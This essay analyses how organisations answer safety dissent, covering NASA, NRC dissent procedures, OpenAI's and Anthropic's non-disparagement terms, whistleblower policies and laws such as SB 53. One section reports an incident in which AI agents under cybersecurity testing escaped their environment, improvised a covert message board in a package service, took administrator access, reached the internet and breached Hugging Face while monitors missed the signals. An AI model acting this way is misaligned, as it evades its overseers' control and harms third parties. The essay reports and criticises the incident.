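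The low cost of checking matters for judging NASA's priorities. A company that rejects a fifty-million-dollar delay may still value safety highly, but one that rejects an inexpensive look at possible damage has less of an excuse. The board later concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but possible, which weakens the managers' best excuse, that photographs would have been useless because the crew could not have repaired the wing. Ham had said during the flight that there was not much anyone could do about foam damage, but nobody had worked out in January whether a rescue was possible, because managers had not accepted that there was a problem to solve.

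### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, able to run commands and use software, and their task was ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws.

Two employees had warned executives months earlier, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In emails, they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests to gauge how advanced they were and keep them secure. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Business Standard (2026), which carried the article under the same headline,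 includes the employees' statement that OpenAI added no security protocols afterward.

If the article gives the whole reply, the reply fails the check on technical content. Monitoring might have been adequate, or too expensive for the benefit, but a release date is not evidence of either. The reply would also have left the burden of proof on the employees, whose complaint was that the company was not collecting enough information.

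Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made an earlier complaint about the burden of proof. In March 2025 he said the company's blog post on its approach to safety treated concerns as alarmist unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" (Fortune, 2025). Brundage was interpreting a public document after he had left, so his criticism is weak evidence of how executives answered particular emails a year later.

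The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, a month before the New York Times article, is better evidence, and it supports the substance of the employees' worry. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work, mainly on models that staff used for coding rather than on research tests. OpenAI says in the report that the expanded system it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

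The report also describes signals that staff saw before the breach:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. The agents had built it inside Artifactory, a service meant to supply them with software packages. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
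- On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaws they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI acted on the July discovery, but its fix was too narrow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It is unclear whether the team that saw it in May raised an alarm. If nobody did, the May episode was a failure to pass on information and shows little about how OpenAI treats dissent. The June decision is closer to a rejected warning, although the warning came from a machine. The report gives the on-call staff's advice but not their reasons.

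Outside reviewers could not fill these gaps. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, to analyze the breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The May and June signals and the employees' emails fell outside that week.

OpenAI gave the New York Times a general response. According to a Chinese-language summary of the article on the news site DoNews (Yang, 2026), spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. These statements don't establish what executives did about the two emails.

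OpenAI made more substantial changes after the breach. When an alert pages the safety, security and research teams, the company now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of what happened on 27 June. OpenAI also says it will define who can stop a test and how staff should escalate concerns about a model's behavior.

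Some of OpenAI's other measures were expensive. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack, and delayed its next major model, Astra. These steps are evidence that safety had become a higher priority, but OpenAI took them under intense publicity and inquiries from state attorneys general. They are weaker evidence of how it would have responded if two employees had raised concerns and no breach had occurred.

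#### What the anonymous sources leave open

The New York Times says it saw the employees' messages, so there is documentary evidence of the warning. It is unclear from the article whether its reporters also read the executives' reply. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who were anonymous because they were not authorized to speak publicly. That is a common reason for anonymity, but not knowing who they are means outsiders can't check what they knew about the company's other security work.

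Several other facts would affect the verdict. The article does not identify the employees' specialty or the executives who answered them. "Months before" could mean before or after agents first misused Artifactory in the spring. A one-sentence paraphrase of the executives' answer may leave out a technical explanation or a promise to look at monitoring later. OpenAI may also have had security work under way that the two employees didn't know about.

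The link between the release date and the breach is also uncertain. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and is now on the market. The executives may have been rushing different tests from the ones that went wrong. If so, their reported reply would still be a poor answer to a question about monitoring, but it would not show that a deadline caused the attack.

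The later dismissals of three safety researchers, which NPR covered, don't reveal the missing reply either. For now, the most defensible reading is that the employees were right about a real weakness and that the only public answer doesn't address it. OpenAI could change that reading by releasing the exchange with the names removed.

### Two formal systems for disagreement

Some organizations try to guarantee dissenters an answer through a written procedure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *differing professional opinion* process, for example, lets staff challenge an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy question.

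An employee normally begins by talking to a supervisor. If that doesn't settle the matter, the employee submits a written statement explaining the agency's position, the objection to it and what could happen if it isn't changed. Managers appoint a panel of people who did not help form the disputed position, and the employee can suggest candidates for one seat. The panel examines the issue and reports to a senior manager, who issues a written decision. An employee who still disagrees can appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff manager.

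Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast, took this route in 2013. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that important equipment could survive shaking from newly studied earthquake faults. A panel reviewed his case, and the agency rejected his position. He appealed, and the executive director upheld that decision in 2014. Peck still got a technical reply from people other than his own supervisor, and a written reason that outside experts could dispute.

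NASA adopted a formal dissent procedure after Columbia. Its rules for space flight programs let a team member agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides together write up the facts they agree on, their differing positions and what each recommends, then present this jointly to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal to the level above, and eventually to the head of NASA. The agency also set up *technical authorities*, senior engineering, safety and medical staff whose funding and reporting lines are separate from the programs they oversee.

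Both procedures do well on the checks for an appeal and a recorded reason. NASA's joint write-up is especially useful because a manager has to engage with the objection to help write it. Neither procedure removes the dissenter's reluctance to speak up. NASA's applies only when somebody asks for it, and Rocha had stopped short of sending an email. In both systems, the organization's own leaders also make the final decision, and they may share the priorities the dissenter is challenging.

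An organization's figures on its dissent procedure can be misleading. Staff who file very few dissents may have little to object to, or they may be afraid to file. If dissenters rarely win, managers may be stubborn, or supervisors may be settling the strong cases before they reach a panel. Reports of reprisal from people who have used the procedure are better evidence, since they bear directly on whether the next person will try it. The Union of Concerned Scientists read the reprisal study as showing a chilling effect in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own offices, even though the commission had a dissent procedure. Announcing a reporting channel, as OpenAI's spokesman did, therefore shows much less than producing the written answers people received through it.

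### Hindsight and the warnings that came true

The Columbia and Hugging Face breach cases are both subject to selection bias. Investigators and reporters looked for earlier warnings because something had gone wrong. People rarely search the emails of a mission that lands safely, so the public mostly hears about the dissenters who turned out to be right.

*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened, also distorts how people judge a warning. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in 1975 by giving people descriptions of little-known historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told some groups how the event had ended, with a different ending for each group. People who were told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who were told none, and were largely unaware that knowing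 the ending had influenced them.

The objection is a good one against any argument that infers from a warning that an organization didn't care. Suppose two companies each receive 100 safety warnings, of which five are sound. One company investigates all 100 and acts on four of the five sound ones, while the other investigates none. Both could still have an accident that an employee had predicted, and news reports of the prediction would look much the same.

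The careful company would have a technical answer to the warning it misjudged, written before the accident, while the careless one would have nothing or a note about the deadline. The checks therefore concern what managers did with a warning rather than whether it came true, so a reader can apply them using only what people knew at the time. Hal Gehman, the chairman of the Columbia board, made a similar distinction when he testified to Congress. Furniss reported that Gehman did not know whether photographs would have changed the outcome but was still unhappy with how NASA had made the decision.

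In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. Discovery flew in July and landed safely. The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, any more than an accident would have proved him careless. The decision passes most of the checks because two senior officials could object on the record and Griffin answered with a reason that addressed the danger to the crew.

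OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to a faster response. Hindsight is a reasonable defense of the leaders who handled the July outage, if they really did not know about the message board. It is a weaker defense of the 27 June decision, because responders had already traced the suspicious activity to agents using a package service to communicate and to move through the network. Responders may have expected some suspicious activity from a test of hacking ability, but the test did not call for this, and they could see that without knowing about Hugging Face.

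Hindsight is a smaller problem for the two employees' emails, since readers need only the executives' answer to judge whether it addressed a question about monitoring. Selection bias is a larger problem, because executives at a company the size of OpenAI may receive many warnings, and outsiders don't know how many they answered well.

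## Reading the contracts and policies that govern speech

A company writes its contracts and speaking-up policies before it knows who will object or whether the objection will prove right, so hindsight can't distort their wording the way it can distort a reader's view of an old email. The documents show how the company prepared for dissent in general, including what it was ready to pay or threaten to keep people quiet.

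Contracts are imperfect evidence of a company's priorities because lawyers copy clauses from one agreement into the next, so an executive may have signed terms that nobody at the company ever discussed. A reader has to find out which terms are common, which ones the company added, and how it used them.

### How a clause can silence a safety concern

Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company believing that it skipped a test for dangerous behavior. A confidentiality clause stops her from sharing internal information, such as the test schedule. She can still call the company careless, but she can't produce the evidence, so the company can dismiss her claim. Most companies need a clause like this, because rivals could otherwise get their secrets by hiring their staff.

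A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids the signer to criticize the company, even if the criticism is true. Defamation law already lets a company sue over damaging falsehoods, so the agreement mainly adds control over accurate statements and opinions. Fortune (2023) reported that such clauses had long been standard in severance contracts, in an article about a US labor board decision that threatened to invalidate them.

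In a release of claims, an employee gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened, such as an unfair dismissal. This matters for safety because lawsuits can make documents public. For example, Boisjoly sued, and his lawyers gave the court Charles Locke's explanation of why Thiokol moved him and McDonald, so outsiders can now read it.

A *carve-out* is an exception to these clauses, usually for reports to a government agency. It lets the engineer give a regulator the test records without breaking her contract. If a law against retaliation covers both the content of her report and the agency she sends it to, the report is also a *protected disclosure*. But a carve-out for regulators does not let her warn the public or an outside researcher, and it is of little use if no agency has authority over the danger. If the carve-out requires her to get the company's consent before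 she reports, the company learns who she is and can refuse.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years working on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams. He announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, gives a detailed chronology of what followed. On 11 May Kokotajlo wrote that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, and that the equity he gave up by refusing was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He explained that he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted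 on joining still applied.

Six days later, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that the agreement barred former staff from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives. It also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

Vested equity is the part of an employee's shares, or in OpenAI's case "units", that the employee has already earned. On 22 May Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, which showed that OpenAI's separation letter told departing employees they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release contained the non-disparagement clause. The holding company that handled the equity had nearly arbitrary power over former employees' units under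 its incorporation documents.

OpenAI also set short deadlines. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents gave the departing employee seven days to make a decision that could involve millions of dollars.

The ban on mentioning the agreement kept its other terms hidden. People deciding whether to sign could not learn from those who had left before them. Outsiders could not tell whether former employees who didn't criticize OpenAI were satisfied or had promised to keep quiet. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, one former employee recalled being released from the non-disparagement clause and then realizing that the ban on mentioning it still applied. The person said nothing in public until OpenAI's human resources staff gave permission.

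#### What the executives said and signed

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the first Vox article. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company would not take away anyone's vested equity and was already changing its exit documents. Gizmodo reported that he apologized for the threat to equity, saying he "did not know" about it and should have.

The leaked documents made that harder to believe. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and its vice president of people had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. In a message to staff, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox's second article, Kwon acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. He said the team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the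 blame for the delay. AIWI's chronology dates the practice to 2017.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the clause. The exceptions were people whose agreements were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. OpenAI said it would also drop the clause from its standard exit papers.

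AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, but only five had publicly confirmed their release when AIWI wrote its account. Others may have been released without saying so. Most people have no reason to announce it, and some may have felt, like the commenter on LessWrong, that they were not allowed to.

#### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism of their products' risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks after other channels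 have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The request about confidential information is the hardest for a company to grant, because an employee may misjudge which secrets bear on safety and nobody can undo a leak. OpenAI has not accepted this request. On the web page accompanying its *Raising Concerns Policy*, the company says it still prohibits revealing trade secrets, apart from protected disclosures, and cites the technology's importance to national security. In reply to the letter, an OpenAI spokesperson agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to the company's anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. OpenAI had opened the hotline in April 2024, a month before the Vox articles, so it had at least one channel in place before the publicity.

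One signatory, Neel Nanda, was working at Google DeepMind at the time and, according to AIWI, still leads a research team there. This counts in Google's favor, but only slightly, because most of the anger that summer was directed at OpenAI and tolerating the signature did Google little harm.

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a press release from their law firm, Luskin (2024) said the company's employment contracts were illegal and stopped staff from taking concerns to federal authorities. The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

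The whistleblowers alleged four violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements had to stay secret, even though their own terms broke the law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress offers to people whose reports lead to successful enforcement.

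Correcting the wording would not necessarily have ended OpenAI's liability. The SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR in 2015 over a confidentiality statement that KBR had agreed to fix. In January 2024, JPMorgan agreed to pay $18 million for breaking the same rule. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements in July 2024, and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote separately in August. Neither OpenAI nor the SEC has disclosed whether the complaint led to any action.

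Rule 21F-17 protects only a narrow set of safety warnings. If an engineer thinks a model is dangerous, the rule protects her in telling the SEC that the company misled investors about the danger. It doesn't help her if the company was reckless but broke no securities law.

### Boilerplate or a deliberate choice?

One reading of the dispute is that OpenAI inherited standard legal language and failed to notice how harsh it was. Non-disparagement clauses are common, and executives sign many papers without reading them closely. OpenAI is not known to have canceled anyone's vested units. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee who had signed the release wrote that suing somebody for a true and reasonable remark had seemed too absurd to be what the clause meant. After later getting legal advice, the same person thought the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

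But a California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Companies usually buy silence with severance pay, which the employee has not earned and can turn down. OpenAI was threatening to take away compensation that people had already earned.

Somebody also had to write the incorporation terms that gave the company power over the units, put the 60-day condition in the letter, and send each departing employee papers that expired within a week. The staff who ran this process must have known what they were asking people to sign, although a single copied paragraph could go unnoticed for years.

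The signatures are weaker evidence of what the executives knew than the headlines suggested. Altman's signature on a set of incorporation documents shows that he could have known about the power over equity, but he may not have read them, since busy chief executives do sign such documents unread. Kwon's signature is stronger evidence, because the letter he signed stated the condition in plain language.

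Kwon's defense also creates a problem for the company, because if the team caught the provision in about mid-April, OpenAI knew for roughly a month that former employees were under a threat it now called a mistake. It told them so only after Vox published. Rewriting standard contracts can easily take a month, but OpenAI could have emailed former staff in an afternoon to say that their equity was safe.

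The boilerplate reading is therefore plausible for Altman but hard to accept for OpenAI as a whole. There is much less evidence that anyone designed the terms specifically to suppress safety concerns. The clause covered every kind of criticism, including complaints about pay or bad managers, and whoever wrote it may simply have wanted to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. Even so, the agreement put the company's reputation ahead of a former employee's freedom to warn people, and for years nobody with the power to change that did.

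OpenAI's correction is some evidence of its values, because the company gave up a real power over hundreds of people. But it did so within a week of the first article and under heavy criticism, so the correction is weaker evidence than an earlier, unforced change would have been.

### Anthropic's severance terms

In July 2024, after LessWrong users drew attention to similar terms at Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the site that the company had routinely included non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the clauses since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people raising safety concerns.

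Anthropic had never tied the clause to vested equity, so someone who refused to sign risked only the severance pay on offer. This makes it much more plausible that the clause was boilerplate than it is in OpenAI's case. Lawyers' templates for start-ups also often contain both a non-disparagement clause and a ban on discussing the agreement.

But the secrecy was similar, and Anthropic was slow to admit it. McCandlish first wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. Anthropic then explained that it was not denying that it had used confidential agreements, only saying that everyone could now talk about them. It also released the former employee from the whole clause.

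Anthropic says it began removing the terms about a month before the public discussion, which suggests the OpenAI scandal prompted it to check its own contracts. But people who had already signed did not learn that Anthropic no longer meant to hold them to the clause until outsiders raised the subject.

### What the speaking-up policies promise

Since 2024, the leading frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, have disclosed more of their internal reporting rules. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025. The others have released only fragments or described their rules in answers to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's policy, AIWI's reviews, and the Future of Life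 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence collected until 3 June.

| Company | What staff can report | Who receives it | Anonymity | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Managers, the compliance team or the Integrity Line; for misconduct, also HR and Legal | Yes, with messages in both directions | Banned, but "performance management" does not count |
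| Anthropic | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and safeguarding models | The officer responsible for that policy, or the president if the report is about that officer | Yes, through an outside service | Banned |
| Google DeepMind | Concerns under Google's code of conduct | Several channels listed in the code | No two-way anonymous channel found | Banned in the code |
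| Meta | Concerns under its code of conduct; AI-risk rules were still in development | Several channels; AI-risk reports would reach the chief AI officer | Yes, under the planned AI-risk rules | Banned in the code |
| xAI | No public policy; the company says staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | An official described only in a survey answer | No public information | Banned, according to a survey answer |

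xAI told the institute that it had a non-public policy, as the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records. The Information reported that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one of them, which it did not name, replied with a cease-and-desist letter.

#### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. When an employee reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews people, and the employee should normally get an update within 30 days. In some cases, including alleged retaliation, OpenAI may check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

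The compliance team usually handles a safety concern without a formal investigation. It consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then send the issue to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people are already deciding. An employee who reported anonymously is told when the review is over. OpenAI rightly argues that safety questions need a lot of context and that people can disagree about them in good faith, but the policy doesn't promise an answer to the technical content of the concern. If senior executives had knowingly decided to skip a test, the review could end by confirming only that the right people had made the decision.

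The policy also limits whom staff may tell. They can go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without notifying the company. Journalists and outside researchers are not on that list, and OpenAI counts unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. According to an appendix, European Union law protects going public in some circumstances. NPR reported that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch co-leads AIWI, which has campaigned for stronger protections.

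The definition of retaliation also has a gap. It covers demotion, reduced responsibilities and isolation, which is roughly what happened to Boisjoly and McDonald, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company has to be able to manage poor performers who have raised concerns, yet a manager who wanted to punish someone for raising them would probably call the punishment performance management.

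#### How outsiders rate the policies

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. It found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. One improvement was to give the compliance team a central role. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) had directed staff to their manager, HR, the hotline or the legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticized the reliance on the legal team, because the same lawyers would defend the company if an employee sued.

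AIWI still found no way for an employee to appeal the outcome, and no clear evidence that the compliance team is independent of executives. It also doubted that the ban on retaliation gives employees any protection they could enforce in court beyond what the law already provides. Most OpenAI staff work at will, which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason.

Anthropic's policy is narrower. AIWI noted in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that the policy leaves other kinds of wrongdoing to unpublished policies. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's promise to monitor compliance and to have insiders and outsiders review it. It also observed that Anthropic had published the policy without a scandal or a regulator forcing it to, which makes the decision better evidence of what the company values.

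The Future of Life Institute scores each policy out of ten by averaging the scores for five groups of questions. In mid-2026 Anthropic got 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Small differences between these scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy says its Integrity Line lets the company communicate with people who stay anonymous. Full marks on that question would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. Google's score depends partly on its own survey answers about rules that outsiders can't read.

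In July 2025, OpenAI scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) with 3.56, while the international standard for whistleblowing systems would have earned 8.35. Scores have risen since then. By November, the institute had raised Google's score from 1.54 to 4.9. Missing information counts as zero, so some of the improvement may come from companies disclosing more about rules they already had.

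None of the five has regularly published figures on how its system works, such as how many reports it received, how many led to a change, or how many people later complained of retaliation. AIWI's *AI Companies* treats publishing such figures as a higher level of transparency than publishing the policy itself. Anthropic came closest by sharing some informal usage information in a review with METR.

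Those figures would help staff decide whether to use the hotline. AIWI notes that 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involve people who first reported internally. Most people report internally first, as they did in 75 percent of successful SEC cases in 2021, so internal reporters would make up most of the retaliation cases even if reporting internally carried no extra risk. The gap between the two figures still suggests some extra risk, partly because an employer can't punish someone for a report it never hears about.

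Meta's record shows why a reader should check how a company enforces its agreements as well as what its policies say. Meta's policy scores improved in 2026, but the company was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. The Future of Life Institute reports that an emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her dispute is not mainly about AI safety, but it shows Meta engineers who have signed similar agreements that the company is willing to enforce them.

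### A checklist for reading these documents

For a contract:

1. What does a person lose by refusing to sign? A threat to pay they have already earned is much worse than an offer of extra money.
2. Can they say that the agreement exists? If not, silence from former staff tells outsiders very little.
3. How long do they have to decide? A week is rarely enough to find a lawyer and get advice.
4. Does the carve-out let them give confidential documents to a regulator without asking or telling the company?
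5. Has the company enforced the clause, or formally released the people who signed it?

For a speaking-up policy:

1. Does it cover dangers that break no law? Many AI risks fall into this group.
2. Who handles a report about the chief executive? Look for a named recipient outside management, such as a board committee.
3. Will somebody answer the substance of the concern, or only confirm that the review is finished?
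4. What does the definition of retaliation leave out, and who decides whether an exception applies?
5. Can an employee appeal, or enforce the promise in court?
6. Does the company publish how many reports it receives and what it changed because of them?

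## Separating legal duty from company choice

The law requires some of the promises that companies make in their speaking-up policies. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to give certain staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers. Even a developer that cares little about safety has to set up such a channel, so outsiders now learn little from its existence.

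A company's behavior is more informative when it goes beyond the legal minimum. OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law. OpenAI's current policy also invites any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm, whereas SB 53 requires a channel only for catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act. Anthropic's case is less clear, because it published its policy in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. The law didn't require Anthropic to publish the policy, but preparing to comply may have prompted it to.

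Harsh treatment needs the same check. The law usually permits a dismissal without requiring it, which leaves the choice to the company. A company might argue that it had to dismiss someone who leaked a trade secret, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, but a warning or a loss of access can also be a reasonable effort.

Weak penalties also leave a company some choice. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The developers with the heaviest duties under SB 53 have revenues above $500 million, so the fine alone would not deter them. An employee can also sue, which could cost the company far more. Still, a company that obeys a law with weak penalties deserves slightly more credit than one that would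 face ruin for breaking it.

### Finding the legal minimum

A dissenter's legal protection depends on whether the law covers the person, what they report, and whom they report it to, and on what they can recover if the company punishes them.

The answers depend heavily on the industry and the place of work. No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Employee Protection Statutes*, a guide from the House of Representatives, has entries for clean air, commercial trucks and consumer products, among many others. The date also matters. The aviation statute named only airlines and their contractors until December 2020, when Congress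 extended it to aircraft manufacturers after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The table compares the main protections for aviation and nuclear workers with those for AI staff in California and the European Union. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles complaints under both the aviation and nuclear laws. OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* contains the text of the aviation law.

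| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation (49 U.S.C. 42121) | Staff of airlines, aircraft makers and designers, and their contractors and suppliers | Actual or alleged violations of federal air-safety rules | The employer or the federal government | Complaint to OSHA within 90 days; reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| US nuclear (42 U.S.C. 5851) | Staff of nuclear operators, their contractors and the federal nuclear agencies | Suspected violations of federal nuclear law | Mainly the employer, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or Congress in testimony | Complaint to OSHA within 180 days; reinstatement, back pay and damages |
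| California (SB 53 and Labor Code 1102.5) | Any employee, for violations of law; only staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, for catastrophic risks | Violations of any law, including SB 53; dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk | For violations, any government agency; for catastrophic risks, the state attorney general or a federal authority; for both, people inside the company with authority to act | Lawsuit for damages or a court order; a state fine of up to $10,000 |
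| EU (whistleblower directive and AI Act) | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, plus relatives and people who help them | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Compensation and temporary court orders under national law |

It is unclear which AI staff can report a catastrophic risk under SB 53. They must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could cover much of a company, including everyone who works on information security, or only part of its safety team. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

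Under SB 53, covered staff may use the anonymous channel if they honestly believe there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they also have "reasonable cause" to believe it. Suppose an engineer reports a danger in good faith but on thin evidence, and the company works out who sent the report. The company may be legally free to punish her, so it deserves some credit if it chooses not to.

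The EU directive protects a wider group of people from reprisals, including a whistleblower's spouse who works at the same company. This matters in AI, where couples often both work in the industry. EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, so the details can differ between Ireland and France, for example.

### Dangers that break no law

Most US whistleblower laws exist to help the government enforce its rules. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that existing protections generally cover only reports of legal violations. That gives courts and employers a fairly clear line to follow. If a law protected reports of danger, someone would have to decide how much danger is enough to qualify, and that can be a hard technical question.

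The limit causes less trouble in aviation and nuclear power, where regulations are detailed enough that many dangers are also suspected violations. An engineer worried about a cracked component can often cite a design or maintenance standard, while an AI engineer worried about a model's behavior may find no equivalent rule.

California's general whistleblower law would not protect an employee who warned the government about a dangerous AI model's release unless the release broke some law. The Institute for Law & AI illustrated this gap with the example of a company that releases a model despite tests showing it will give very effective help with making a biological weapon once a user gets round its safeguards. If the company fired the employee for the warning, a court might still protect them if the dismissal violated a clearly established public policy, but it is hard to predict whether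 one would.

SB 53 closes part of the gap by creating new duties. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they may not make materially misleading statements about those risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Any employee can report a suspected breach of these duties to the government.

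Staff in the narrower covered group can also report a "specific and substantial danger" that breaks no law, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the development, storage, use or deployment of a developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

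- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The first figure includes serious injuries as well as deaths, and the total must exceed 50. Commentators sometimes incorrectly shorten this to fifty deaths.

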